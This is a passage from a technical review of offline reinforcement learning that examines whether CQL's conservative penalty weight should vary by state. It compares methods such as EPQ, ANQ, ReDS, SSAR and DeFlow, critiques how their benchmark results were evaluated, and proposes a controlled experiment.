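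Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a reference that also depends on the action. They train a separate network for Qβ(s, a), the value of taking action a and then behaving like the drivers, and add η · (Qβ − Q) to every backup. Once the updates settle,

> Q(s, a) = ( backup + η · Qβ(s, a) ) / (1 + η)

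With their setting of η = 0.35, the backup gets 74 per cent of the weight and the drivers' value gets 26 per cent. In cell 4, the inflated backup is 1.17 and the drivers' value is 0.729, so the weighted average is 1.06, which removes about a quarter of the error.

Unlike a floor, the correction lowers the policy's values even when they exceed the drivers' because the policy really is better. The effect compounds because every later state's value is mixed in the same way. Five steps ahead, the policy's own future has a weight of 0.74⁵, or 0.22, before discounting, and the rest reflects what the drivers would have done. This is a disadvantage in a long maze where the drivers performed poorly.

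The proof that the updates converge requires γ + η to be less than 1. With η = 0.35, γ would have to be below 0.65, but 0.99 is usual on these benchmarks. At these values of γ and η, repeated updates can diverge. If a policy alternates between two cells whose values have equal and opposite errors, each round of updates multiplies the errors by 1.34. The program computes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, which should damp the growth, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

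Dong and colleagues compared Q-values with actual returns on two walker2d datasets. The difference was large without the correction, shrank as η increased and grew again when η was too large. Any error in Qβ carries over directly to Q, and Qβ depends on a model of the drivers' actions.

### Searching near the recorded actions

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave out both the penalty and the model of the behaviour policy. Their method, ANQ, allows the backup to use any action close enough to a recorded one. The allowed distance from a recorded action a is

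> radius = ε · exp( −c · A(s, a) )

where A is the advantage and ε and c are settings. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the radius is 0.04 around an action with an advantage of +1 and 0.27 around one with an advantage of −1. The learner stays close to good actions and searches more widely around bad ones. Training repeats four steps:

1. Fit V(s) to the values of the shifted actions, using an expectile that approximates the highest of them.
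2. Train Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′).
3. Train a helper network to shift each recorded action in the direction that raises Q, with a charge for large shifts that is higher for actions with a high advantage.
4. Train the policy to imitate the shifted actions, with more weight on the better ones.

In the pillar example, a radius of 0.3 around −1 and +1 allows small changes to either turn but excludes driving straight into the pillar, which BEAR's constraint allowed. Mao and colleagues also prove that the neighbourhoods together approximate the data's support, given enough records in a state. With six joints, halving the approximation distance takes at least 64 times as many records. In continuous tasks most states occur only once, so the theorem guarantees little there.

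ANQ is least cautious where the learner estimates that a recorded action is very bad, because the radius is largest there. With the settings above, an advantage of −3 gives a radius of 2.0, enough to reach every action between −1 and 1 from a recorded action of 0. Mao and colleagues argue that errors in the advantage matter little, because the learner computes it only for recorded actions and uses it only as a rough guide. But errors in the Q-values can still distort the backup. In the hallway, the faulty record would have a high advantage, so ANQ would stay close to the action of hitting the wall and pass that action's inflated value on to earlier states.

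On mixtures of random and expert data, ANQ generally beat CQL, IQL and SPOT (a support-constraint method), and its lead grew as the share of expert data shrank. A radius that varied with the advantage worked better than a fixed one. When the penalty on large shifts was too small, the Q-values diverged on some runs.

### Benchmark scores

The next table gives average normalised scores on the nine running datasets of medium, medium-replay and medium-expert quality, and on the six AntMaze datasets. Each CQL column shows CQL's average in the same comparison. The MCQ scores come from Yeom and colleagues, and SVR's AntMaze score from a rerun by Dong and colleagues.

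| Method | Running | CQL | AntMaze | CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 74.0 | 63.9 | – | – |
| MCQ | 88.5 | 77.6 | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| SVR | 91.4 | 75.4 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| EPQ | 90.9 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| ACL-QL | 89.6 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 87.4 | 72.0 | 62.9 | 22.2 |
| ANQ | 89.8 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 36.3 |

Every method beat CQL by 10 to 16 points on the running tasks. Excluding the 2021 method, their averages differ by only four points, although they relax the penalty in very different ways. These scores are good evidence that CQL is too strict on such data, but they do not show which remedy is best.

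The AntMaze scores vary more and are less reliable. MCQ scored below CQL there. EPQ averaged 71.0 in its own paper but 54.4 when Kim and Oh ran it. SVR scored only 7.7, but the settings may have been at fault, because the same rerun gave IQL 27.2, against 65.4 in the ANQ comparison. Part of the lead that Dong and colleagues report probably comes from their diffusion policy, a generative model that can represent several distinct ways of acting. DQL, an earlier method with a diffusion policy but no such correction, scored 84.4 on the running tasks and 57.1 on AntMaze in the same comparison.

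EPQ's advantage over CQL on the robotic hand depended largely on CQL's settings. EPQ averaged 27.7 over eight datasets and CQL 11.7. When Yeom and colleagues gave CQL the same fixed entropy weight, fixed penalty weight and lower discount factor as EPQ, its average rose to 23.8, which closed three-quarters of the gap.

The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Wu and colleagues used the same settings across all of each robot's running datasets. EPQ adds four settings to CQL's, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that finding good values may require some interaction with the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

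## Do real datasets need a different weight in each state?

Most methods that relax CQL's penalty beat it on the running tasks, so CQL's usual penalty is probably too strong there. The weight may be too high for the dataset as a whole, in which case a lower α would fix it. Or the dataset may need a high weight in some states and a low one in others, in which case no single α would work. Benchmark scores rarely distinguish these explanations, because a method that weakens the penalty in selected states also weakens it on average.

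### Measuring variation between states

Computing differential concentrability, the theoretical measure of how uneven a dataset is, requires the density of the data in every state. That density is hard to estimate when states are continuous, so Singh and colleagues use a simpler measure. They train CQL on the dataset, freeze the resulting policy and compute its divergence D(s) from the behaviour policy in the recorded states. They then take the standard deviation of D(s) over those states.

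For a policy that always takes one action, a D of 13 means that one driver in 14 took that action, and a D of 253 means that one in 254 did.

The table sets the measurements beside the gains from ReDS, in points. The AntMaze gains are averages over the medium and large mazes.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of D(s) | Largest D(s) | ReDS minus CQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntMaze, standard "play" | 2 | 13 | – |
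| AntMaze, standard "diverse" | 2 | 11 | – |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 81.6 | +0.2 |
| AntMaze, biased | 9 | 31 | −2 |
| AntMaze, noisy | 18 | 253 | +14.5 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 307.4 | +8.6 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 988.3 | +17.0 |

ReDS scored 9 to 17 points higher than CQL on the three most varied groups of data, and no higher on the two less varied groups where Singh and colleagues compared the two methods. This is the best evidence that variation between states causes over-constraint, but it rests on only five groups, all of which Singh and colleagues built for the purpose. The only datasets in the table that they did not build scored 2. They expect driving and robot data to vary strongly because several people or controllers produce them, but they give no measurements.

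The AntMaze results also fit the theory less well than they appear to in the table. Singh and colleagues designed the biased datasets to imitate the misleading behaviour in the maze of hallways and rooms. A single weight should do worst on these datasets, yet CQL and ReDS scored about the same. In the noisy datasets, the controller's average action is nearly right and mainly its spread changes. A policy can reach a very large D on such data just by varying its actions less. If actions are Gaussian, a policy with the same average action but 2.7 times less spread in each of the ant's eight joints has a D of about 250. D may therefore respond more to noise than to misleading behaviour.

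### A measure that depends on CQL

The measure also changes with the policy that CQL learns, even when the log is the same. In the two-state example, CQL with α = 1 stays close to the drivers' behavior, so D is 0.044 in the hallway and 0.023 in the room. If both states count equally, the standard deviation is 0.01. With α = 0.05, the two divergences are 17.6 and 9, and the standard deviation is 4.3.

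A policy that copies the drivers everywhere scores zero on any dataset, so a low score can mean that the data are even or that α was too high for CQL to depart from them. The score of 2 for standard AntMaze is therefore weak evidence that one weight suits those data. The score can also be above zero when the data are even. If the drivers took all four directions equally often in every cell, and the learned policy always takes the best one in half the cells and has no preference in the rest, D is 3 in half the cells and 0 in the others, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5. Comparing AntMaze with the robot arms is even harder, because Singh and colleagues ran CQL with different settings on each.

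Singh and colleagues give another reason to think that the standard benchmarks are even across states. Many of the policies behind the data were trained with algorithms such as SAC, which they write keep the entropy of the actions uniform across states. But SAC's usual entropy target applies to the average over states, with one coefficient for all of them, much like the Lagrangian version of CQL, so the entropy can still differ a lot from one state to another. Singh and colleagues use the evenness of the benchmarks to explain why BRAC found no benefit from a support constraint, but their measurements of standard data cover only AntMaze.

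### One weight for each dataset

In *ACL-QL*, Wu and colleagues motivate their learned weights by running CQL with α = 1, 10 and 20 on the expert, medium and random datasets for halfcheetah. The highest weight gave higher returns on the expert data and lower returns on the random data. One would expect this, because copying an expert works better than copying a random policy.

Wu and colleagues' result does not require a separate weight for every state-action pair, though they conclude that each should have one. Each of these datasets comes from a single policy, so tuning α separately for each dataset, as ReBRAC does with its two weights, would account for the difference. A direct test would need a log in which expert and random behaviour occur in different states. The "random-expert" datasets from 2020 come close, because a flailing robot and a running one probably spend most of their time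 in different states. CQL scored between 91 and 111 on all three with the same α in every state. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its scores fell as the share of random records grew, but having few expert records could also explain that.

Tuned weights also differ greatly between tasks on newer data. *DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026) lists the settings that several methods use on OGBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes mazes, robot-arm tasks and button puzzles. Flow Q-learning (FQL) sets its weight on staying close to an imitation policy to 10 in the large ant maze, 300 on the cube tasks and 1,000 on the puzzles. ReBRAC's weight in the policy update ranges from 0.003 in the ant mazes to 1 on the task with a single cube. Both methods use the same weight in every state of a task, so these settings show only how much the weight varies between tasks.

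### Fixed and adaptive penalties in DeFlow

Mu and Zhang also compared fixed penalties with one that adjusts itself. Their method, DeFlow, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions and, alongside it, a small second network that shifts each generated action towards a higher Q-value. The penalty is α times the mean squared shift per action dimension. Each round of training updates the Q-network and the imitation model, and also takes these steps:

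1. Generate an action for a recorded state with the imitation model.
2. Update the second network so that its shift raises the Q-value, less the penalty.
3. If the mean squared shift over the batch exceeds a budget δ, raise α. Otherwise, lower it.

The user sets δ for each task. On cube-double, in which a robot arm moves two cubes, δ is 0.001, so a typical shift is about 0.03 on an action scale from −1 to 1. As in the Lagrangian version of CQL, the budget applies to an average over states, and α is the same in every state. The experiment can therefore test an adaptive global weight, but not one that varies by state.

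The table gives scores for five fixed coefficients c and for the adaptive penalty. "Online" is the score after further training in the simulator.

| Task and phase | c = 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube-double, offline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 7 | 48 |
| Cube-double, online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 89 | 93 |
| Puzzle-3x3, offline | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 35 | 23 |
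| Puzzle-3x3, online | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Offline, the best fixed coefficient did about as well as the adaptive penalty on cube-double and better on the puzzle. The adaptive score on cube-double also varied much more between runs (48 ± 13, against 44 ± 2 for c = 1). The fixed penalties did worse when the same coefficient was used both offline and online. With c = 3, the puzzle score was the best offline but fell to 0 online, and with c = 1 the cube score fell from 44 to 10. One global weight that changes over time would be enough to handle this.

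Mu and Zhang note in a correction that their current code squares the fixed coefficient, so a setting of c acts as c². They have not recovered the version of the code that produced the sweep, so they keep the original labels and treat the table as descriptive. If that version had the same fault, the five settings were really 0.0009, 0.01, 0.09, 1 and 9. Neighbouring values would then differ by a factor of 9 to 11 instead of about 3, and a good fixed value could easily lie between two of them. The adaptive α starts at about 2.7, between 1 and 9. The sweep may therefore understate what a well-tuned fixed penalty could achieve.

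The adaptive version adjusts α but still needs tuning, because the user must choose a global δ, and a poor choice can remove almost all of the score. In a separate test on a manipulation task, the score fell from 55 to 27 when δ rose from 0.0005 to 0.005, and to 4 at 0.02.

### Varying CQL's weight on cube-double

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran CQL itself on cube-double with a range of weights. They recorded the success rate and how often the learned policy left the region of recorded behaviour, which they measured as follows:

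1. Pick 32 recorded states, each from the middle of a different run.
2. In each state, draw 1,000 actions from the CQL policy and 1,000 from a policy trained only to imitate the data.
3. Project the actions onto two dimensions and mark the region that should contain 95 per cent of the imitation policy's actions.
4. Compute the share of CQL's actions that fall outside it.

A perfect imitator would score about 5 per cent. The share outside was lowest at α = 2, but the success rate was highest at α = 10. At weights above 10, the success rate fell and the policy stayed no closer to the data.

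Lin and colleagues regard this as a conflict within CQL between staying near the data and choosing good actions. The tabular theory does not predict the rise in the outside share after α = 2, because in that theory a larger α never increases the best policy's average divergence from the data. The cause is probably the networks or the two-dimensional measure. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty squeezes the Q-values together, so that the policy can no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. The policy's shape may matter too. The policy is a Gaussian, so if the recorded actions form two groups, as in the pillar example, its centre can lie where no actions were recorded. Changing α, globally or state by state, would not give the policy a second peak.

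Lin and colleagues computed a separate share for each of the 32 states but report only the average. Reporting each state's share could have addressed state-to-state variation more directly. If the share had been lowest at α = 2 in some states and at α = 20 in others, that would have been evidence for varying the weight by state, in a dataset not designed to need it.

### Whether the penalty is the bottleneck

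Lin and colleagues argue that much of the loss arises in policy extraction, the step that turns learned Q-values into a policy. They instead train a policy only to imitate the data, sample N actions from it at each step and take the one with the highest Q-value.

They tested this on a puzzle with a 4 × 4 grid of buttons, starting from a version of IQL with a generative policy, which succeeded 32 per cent of the time. When they drew two actions from a policy trained in the same way and took the one with the higher Q-value, success rose to 64 per cent, so the Q-values evidently contained useful information that the policy had not learned. Drawing 16 actions from the pure imitation policy and selecting among them the same way raised success to 78 per cent. Over 30 OGBench tasks, the switch to imitation and selection raised IQL's average from 47.9 to 68.5.

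Ordinary Q-learning, with no conservative penalty, also worked well with this kind of selection. It reached 87 per cent on the puzzle, compared with 28 per cent for the standard IQL version in the same table. It scored lower than that version on cube-double (61 against 67) and on a task with several household objects (58 against 64). When the candidate actions already resemble the data, the values of untested actions matter less, and so does the penalty on them. This weakens the case for a varying α. However, Lin and colleagues did not try the selection step with CQL's Q-values, so their results don't show whether a better extraction step would make CQL less sensitive to its weight.

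The number of draws, N, constrains the policy because an action that the imitation policy takes with probability b can be chosen with probability at most 1 − (1 − b)^N. In the two-state example, N = 11 gives the best result, with the robot taking the shortcut 69 per cent of the time and hitting the wall 20 per cent of the time. It earns 0.29, compared with 0.06 for the best single α and 0.90 for the hand-picked pair. One setting for all states can therefore do much better than CQL's best single weight if it acts on the policy differently.

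The best N also differed between goals in the same maze. With IQL's Q-values, Lin and colleagues chose 16, 1, 2, 1 and 1 for the five goals of the large ant maze. The log, the policy and the Q-values were the same for all five, but different goals take the robot through different states. This suggests that the right amount of freedom varies within an ordinary dataset, but the evidence is weak because they chose each N from the test scores, which varied considerably between training runs.

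### Evidence from recorded and human behaviour

A measure that uses only the recorded actions would not depend on CQL's policy. Mu and Zhang compute one as a guide for setting the budget δ. For each state, they find the five most similar recorded states and calculate the variance of the actions there, then average over all states and divide by the number of action dimensions. The averages are 0.007 for puzzle-3x3, 0.013 for cube-double, 0.018 for the large ant maze and 0.026 for a task in which the ant moves a ball. The spread of the variances before averaging would show how much states differ within a dataset, but Mu and Zhang report only the averages, which again compare datasets. The averages are a rough guide even to a single global δ, since the budget they chose is 0.56 times the variance for the large ant maze and 0.08 times for cube-double.

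Jiang and colleagues assert that real datasets share the power-law coverage of the logs they constructed. To support this, they cite general work on power laws and give the example of an industrial plant where the best adjustments to key settings are rare.

Measurements of human data come mostly from research on imitation. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) groups similar states in recordings of people controlling a robot arm and computes the variance of the actions within each group. The result is again one number per dataset, ranging from 0.051 to 0.099 across eight datasets. Low variance does not always mean that people agreed. Datasets from the least skilled operators had fairly low variance even though the operators visibly used different strategies, such as gripping a nut in different places instead of by its handle. The researchers suspect that the variance of single actions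 misses differences that appear only over several steps.

Two studies of robot control examine variation within a task. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) trains a policy on human demonstrations and estimates the entropy of its actions at every moment of each recording by sampling many of them. It then divides the recordings into precise and casual segments, so that the robot can move faster through the casual ones. *HiPolicy* (2026) finds low entropy while the robot grasps an object and high entropy while it approaches. This resembles the contrast between the hallway and the room, although no one added noise to produce it. It is the most direct sign that the amount of variation in human data differs from state to state, but both methods measure the entropy of a trained policy, not of the people's own actions.

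But low entropy may not mean that a state needs a strong penalty. *VOLT* (2026) tested DemoSpeedup on a task in which a robot picks up blocks and carries a tower of them. DemoSpeedup labelled most of the task as needing care, probably because the object's goal position was always the same, so the recorded movements near it were alike. It also switched unexpectedly between fast and careful motion in segments that needed precision throughout. People may act alike because any other action would be dangerous, or only because the experimenter always put the target in the same place. A strong constraint protects the robot in the first case but may restrict it needlessly in the second. None of these studies of human demonstrations trained CQL, so they do not show how much return a single well-tuned weight would lose on such data.

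## Which signal should set the weight, and what explains the reported gains?

A state-dependent weight helps only if the logged data contain a signal that identifies the states needing a strong penalty. The maze of hallways and rooms is a good place to compare candidate signals because the penalty there clearly has to be strong in the hallways and weak in the rooms. Singh and colleagues reported maze results only for AWR, CQL and ReDS, so the claims below about other methods rest only on the definitions of those methods.

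### The signals in the maze

Every cell appears about equally often in the log, so a weight proportional to 1/√n(s) is about the same everywhere. The method then reduces to CQL with a single α, which failed at every setting. Counting state-action pairs does not help either. Since n(s, a) = n(s) · πβ, the count-weighted correction α(π − πβ)/n(s, a) is the ordinary one with α/n(s) in place of α.

ReDS loosens the constraint in the rooms by lowering the values of common poor moves, but it needs advantages that are large compared with its temperature T. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps to go, the right move is worth 0.387 and a wrong move 0.314. At T = 1, the ratio of wrong to right moves under the second policy ρ would be only 8 per cent higher than in the log. ReDS would then be close to CQL with half the weight, which fits poorly with its 80 per cent success. Either T was very low in the maze or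 the learned values were much further apart than the true ones.

SSAR raises the weight where the policy gives the recorded actions too little probability. Its threshold assumes a Gaussian policy, but the maze has five separate moves, so this example uses a fixed threshold on the average of −log π(a|s) instead. Keeping the hallway policy on the recorded move 90 per cent of the time requires a threshold of 0.105. In a room, the recorded moves vary, so even a policy that copies the log exactly scores 0.78. That is above the threshold, so the weight there would rise to its maximum and hold the policy to the misleading direction. A threshold of 2.77 would let the room policy take the right direction nine times in ten, but it would also let the hallway policy take the recorded move only 6 per cent of the time. On the full log, SSAR would tighten the constraint in the rooms and relax it in the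 hallways, which is the reverse of what the maze needs.

SSAR's data selection could fix this, because the advantage filter drops records that are no better than V(s). In a room, staying put is worth 0.9 · V(s) and moving away from the exit is worth less, so in an exact table only the 5 per cent of records that move toward the exit would pass. The policy would agree with the kept records and the weight would fall. But a constant weight would then work as well, because the kept records in a room all move toward the exit.

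The filter is fragile here. IQL's expectile of 0.7 gives the rare right move only 11 per cent of the weight in V, so the values shrink to about an eighth with each further cell from a room's way out. Four cells in, the right move's advantage is less than a five-hundredth of the value at the way out, and a network could easily miss it. In the hallways every advantage is zero, so fitting errors determine which records the filter keeps. On AntMaze, Luo and colleagues instead keep only the runs that reached the goal, but that would probably do worse here. Leaving a room requires several right moves, each made only 5 per cent of the time, so most successful runs would start near the goal, leaving almost no records from the early rooms.

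UNIQ measures how far several estimates of V(s) disagree. V depends only on recorded actions, and every cell has plenty of those, so the estimates should agree in both hallways and rooms. The dangerous errors in a hallway are about moves missing from the log, which don't affect V. Disagreement between Q-networks about the policy's preferred move would suit the maze better. The log contains all five moves in the rooms but only one in a hallway, so the Q-networks can differ on the other four. Even this could fail, because neighbouring cells have similar inputs by design and all the networks may make the same wrong guess. EDAC relies on this kind of disagreement, and it scored zero on all four AntMaze datasets with uneven noise.

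The density of the action sets the weight correctly in the maze without any value estimate. With EPQ's threshold at 0.02, the right move in a room contributes 0.4 to the penalty factor and an unrecorded move contributes 1. But density does poorly in the two-state example if the bad action is a little more common, and Q-networks trained on the same corrupted record will tend to give similar estimates. Counts work in that example but are useless in the maze. A learner with no information about which problem its log contains would need at least two signals.

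### What SSAR's ablations separate

Luo and colleagues ran two ablations that bear on the source of their gains, and plotted the results but did not tabulate them. In one, they kept the data selection but replaced α(s) with a fixed global weight, and the scores fell. They attribute the drop to the fixed weight holding the policy close to the selected records, whereas α(s) lets it improve on them.

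They do not mention tuning the fixed weight for this test, and α(s) differs from that weight in ways besides varying between states. Its limits leave far more room to fall than to rise, so it may well be lower on average. It also changes during training as the threshold widens, and ASPC gained several points from a single weight that changed during training. The ablation supports adaptive weights in general, but it cannot show that the weight has to adapt state by state.

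The other ablation compared ways of choosing the good records in replay data. Keeping only the high-return runs made scores drop sharply and fluctuate, but using the advantage filter did not. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to states that the high-return runs never visit. They also tested the varying weight without any selection. It did badly on low-quality data, as expected from the maze argument, so the varying weight evidently cannot produce the gain alone.

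Two comparisons suggest that selecting good records matters a great deal. FamO2O also varies its constraint by state but uses the whole dataset. When Luo and colleagues ran its CQL version offline on the 12 running datasets, it gained 2.8 points per dataset over plain CQL, against 9.1 for SSAR. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) improved results by favouring good records with the same weights in every state. They replaced ReBRAC's plain imitation term with AWR's weighted one. The new method, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC at every tuning budget on six of nine datasets and lost at every budget on one.

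The AntMaze scores are even harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues added an imitation term to their CQL version there, "to ensure stable performance", that the baseline lacks. The term applies to all records with the same weight in every state, so a method meant to show the value of a varying constraint relies partly on a constant one. The layer normalisation in SSAR's Q-networks has no ablation either.

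### Best checkpoints and three seeds

Singh and colleagues kept each method's best saved policy, which is a fair comparison only if the methods' scores fluctuate equally. Suppose two methods both average 50 throughout training, but the standard deviation of scores across saved policies is 5 for the first and 15 for the second. The best of 20 saved policies will score about 59 for the first method and 78 for the second. That 19-point difference is as large as ReDS's best lead on AntMaze. It is unclear whether ReDS's scores fluctuate more than CQL's, but the scores of the final policies would settle this.

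With three training runs per method, average scores can differ considerably by chance. Luo and colleagues report standard deviations between 4 and 12 across runs for CQL on the medium and large AntMaze datasets. If 10 is typical, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 8. ReDS's leads of 18 and 11 points on the noisy datasets are then 2.2 and 1.3 standard errors, and its 5-point deficit on large-biased is 0.6. The 18-point lead is suggestive, but the other two differences could easily be noise.

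### A constant chosen for each task

UNIQ's tests allow a fairly clean comparison of adaptive and non-adaptive versions. The version with a single value network per level, which cannot adapt, scored slightly higher than the one with three networks, a varying expectile and κ = 0 (59.1 against 57.7). With κ = 1, a fixed expectile averaged 49.0 and the varying one 48.0. Upadhyay calls the single network's good score an artefact, since without disagreement nothing over-penalises hopper-medium-replay. That is a fair description, but the varying expectile did not help in either comparison.

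These are single runs, and they are very noisy. Upadhyay lists the setting with κ = 0 and a varying expectile twice, once as an ablation and once in the sweep over κ. On walker2d-medium it scored 74.7 the first time and 82.5 the second. That 7.8-point difference is larger than UNIQ's 4.6-point lead over IQL on the same dataset.

The choice of κ is a bigger problem for the main results. Upadhyay writes that κ came from "held-out validation returns", without using the simulator. But the returns in held-out records are those of the behaviour policy, which do not depend on κ. Choosing κ this way would require an estimate of the learned policy's return, and the paper does not describe one. The stated reason for setting κ to 0 is that replay data need no extra penalty, yet only one of the three replay datasets got 0, and the other dataset that did was halfcheetah-medium-expert. This pattern is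 hard to explain unless κ was chosen by looking at test scores.

### Unequal tuning

The three teams also spent different amounts of effort on their own methods and on the baselines.

| Method | Settings the team chose for it | Settings for the baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSAR | Return threshold for each medium and expert dataset, separately for CQL and TD3+BC; final threshold width for each group | Defaults of a public code library |
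| ReDS | Temperature, from four values | Copied from the standard versions of the tasks |
| UNIQ | κ and the highest expectile for each task | Scores copied from published reports |

An older comparison shows how much the number of settings tried can matter. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) took published results for seven algorithms, each of which had been tried with between 3 and 30 settings. They then calculated the expected score of the best of B policies drawn at random. If three policies score 10, 50 and 90, the expected best is 50 for B = 1, 76.7 for B = 2 and 90 for B = 3. On one hopper task, behavioural cloning led CQL by 1,794 to 1,773 with one policy and stayed ahead up to a budget of four. CQL reached 2,832 with all 30 of its settings, while behavioural cloning reached 2,179 with its three. A table of best scores would have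 shown CQL far ahead but not that it had been tried with ten times as many settings.

Jackson and colleagues turn this into a stricter protocol. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting that stays the same across datasets. For each dataset they train 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges. They simulate a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of trial episodes. A bandit algorithm uses the results so far to choose which policy to try next, and each trial returns the score of a single episode. This produces a curve of true performance against the number of episodes used.

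Under this protocol, no algorithm was best on every dataset. ReBRAC was best at one or more budgets on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. Jackson and colleagues also tested CQL, but left it out of the general algorithm they built from earlier methods because its "substandard performance does not justify its complexity". Every gain over a CQL baseline in the earlier sections should therefore be read with caution. On AntMaze, the CQL version of SSAR averages 67.8, while ReBRAC, which uses two global weights, averages 76.8.

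The protocol also showed that a few lucky episodes can mislead anyone who chooses among saved policies by trial. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies had poor average returns, but their best single episode scored higher than that of the good policies. While the bandit tried each policy once, its chance of preferring one of these poor policies rose with the number of trials.

Independent reruns would help test the reported gains, and those that rival teams have published give reason for caution. EPQ lost most of its AntMaze lead over CQL when Kim and Oh reran it. Luo and colleagues left FamO2O out of their AntMaze comparison because its developers had published no CQL settings for those tasks and the default settings performed poorly. The gains reported for SSAR, ReDS and UNIQ come from the teams that designed them.

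### An experiment that would separate the views

Most of the confusion comes from comparing whole packages. A better experiment would start from one CQL program, with the same networks, layer normalisation and policy update throughout, and change only the penalty. It would need these versions:

1. A global α, tuned over a wide range that includes values well below the usual ones.
2. A learned α(s), driven by one signal, such as SSAR's agreement with the selected records.
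3. A global α that equals the average of version 2's α(s) at every training step.
4. A shuffled α(s), with the same values as version 2 assigned to the wrong states.
5. An ideal α(s), which uses the data generator's own record of where the actions vary.
6. A global α with SSAR's data selection.
7. ReDS, with its temperature and α both tuned.

Because the loss is linear in α(s), a new random shuffle at every step would average out to the mean weight, and version 4 would duplicate version 3. Instead, the program should divide the states into equal-sized groups of similar states and swap the weights between groups by one rule that stays fixed for the whole run.

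The datasets should differ in how much the behaviour varies between states and in as little else as possible. The AntMaze generator of Singh and colleagues is a good starting point because it already sets the noise by position. One series would begin with the same noise everywhere and move in three steps to the full uneven pattern, keeping the average noise constant. A second would do the same for the misleading push. Noise also changes where the ant goes, so the experimenter would have to even out the coverage afterwards. A fair test of count-based signals would need a third series, with even noise and uneven coverage. The experimenter should measure unevenness from the generator or the recorded actions, because the measure Singh and colleagues used changes with CQL's policy.

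Each version would get the same 20 tuning runs per dataset, with settings drawn from a range fixed in advance, and the same number of trial episodes. The comparison should use the final policies, not the best saved ones. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 16 fresh runs per version. Three runs would be enough only for differences of about 23 points or more.

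The first two series give eight datasets, and running seven versions 36 times on each dataset makes about 2,000 runs. Jackson and colleagues cut CQL's training time to 9.8 minutes per run on a modern graphics card, so the whole experiment would take about two weeks on one card. At the 7.2 hours per run that Luo and colleagues report on an older card, it would take about 20 months.

Different views predict different results:

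| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| The tuned global α keeps up with the ideal α(s) on every dataset | One well-chosen weight is enough |
| The ideal α(s) pulls ahead as the data grow more uneven, and the learned α(s) beats its shuffled copy | Each state needs its own weight, and the signal finds it |
| The ideal α(s) pulls ahead but the learned one does not | Each state needs its own weight, but the signal is wrong |
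| The learned α(s) only matches the global α with the same average | The gain came from the level or timing of the penalty |
| The global α with data selection matches the learned α(s) | The gain came from choosing good records |
| ReDS beats the ideal α(s) | The penalty should depend on the action as well as the state |

Singh and colleagues accept that a well-tuned distribution constraint may be good enough when behaviour varies little between states, so the datasets with the least variation are an important check on the reported gains. If a state-dependent method already leads on those datasets, that lead comes from something other than the state-dependent penalty and should be subtracted from its lead on datasets where behaviour varies more.

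The original maze would be the easiest place to start. It has only 384 cells, so hundreds of runs are feasible, and the ideal α(s) needs just two values, one for hallway cells and one for room cells. If CQL still failed to reach the goal with the best pair of values, a varying weight could not fix the example that motivated it.
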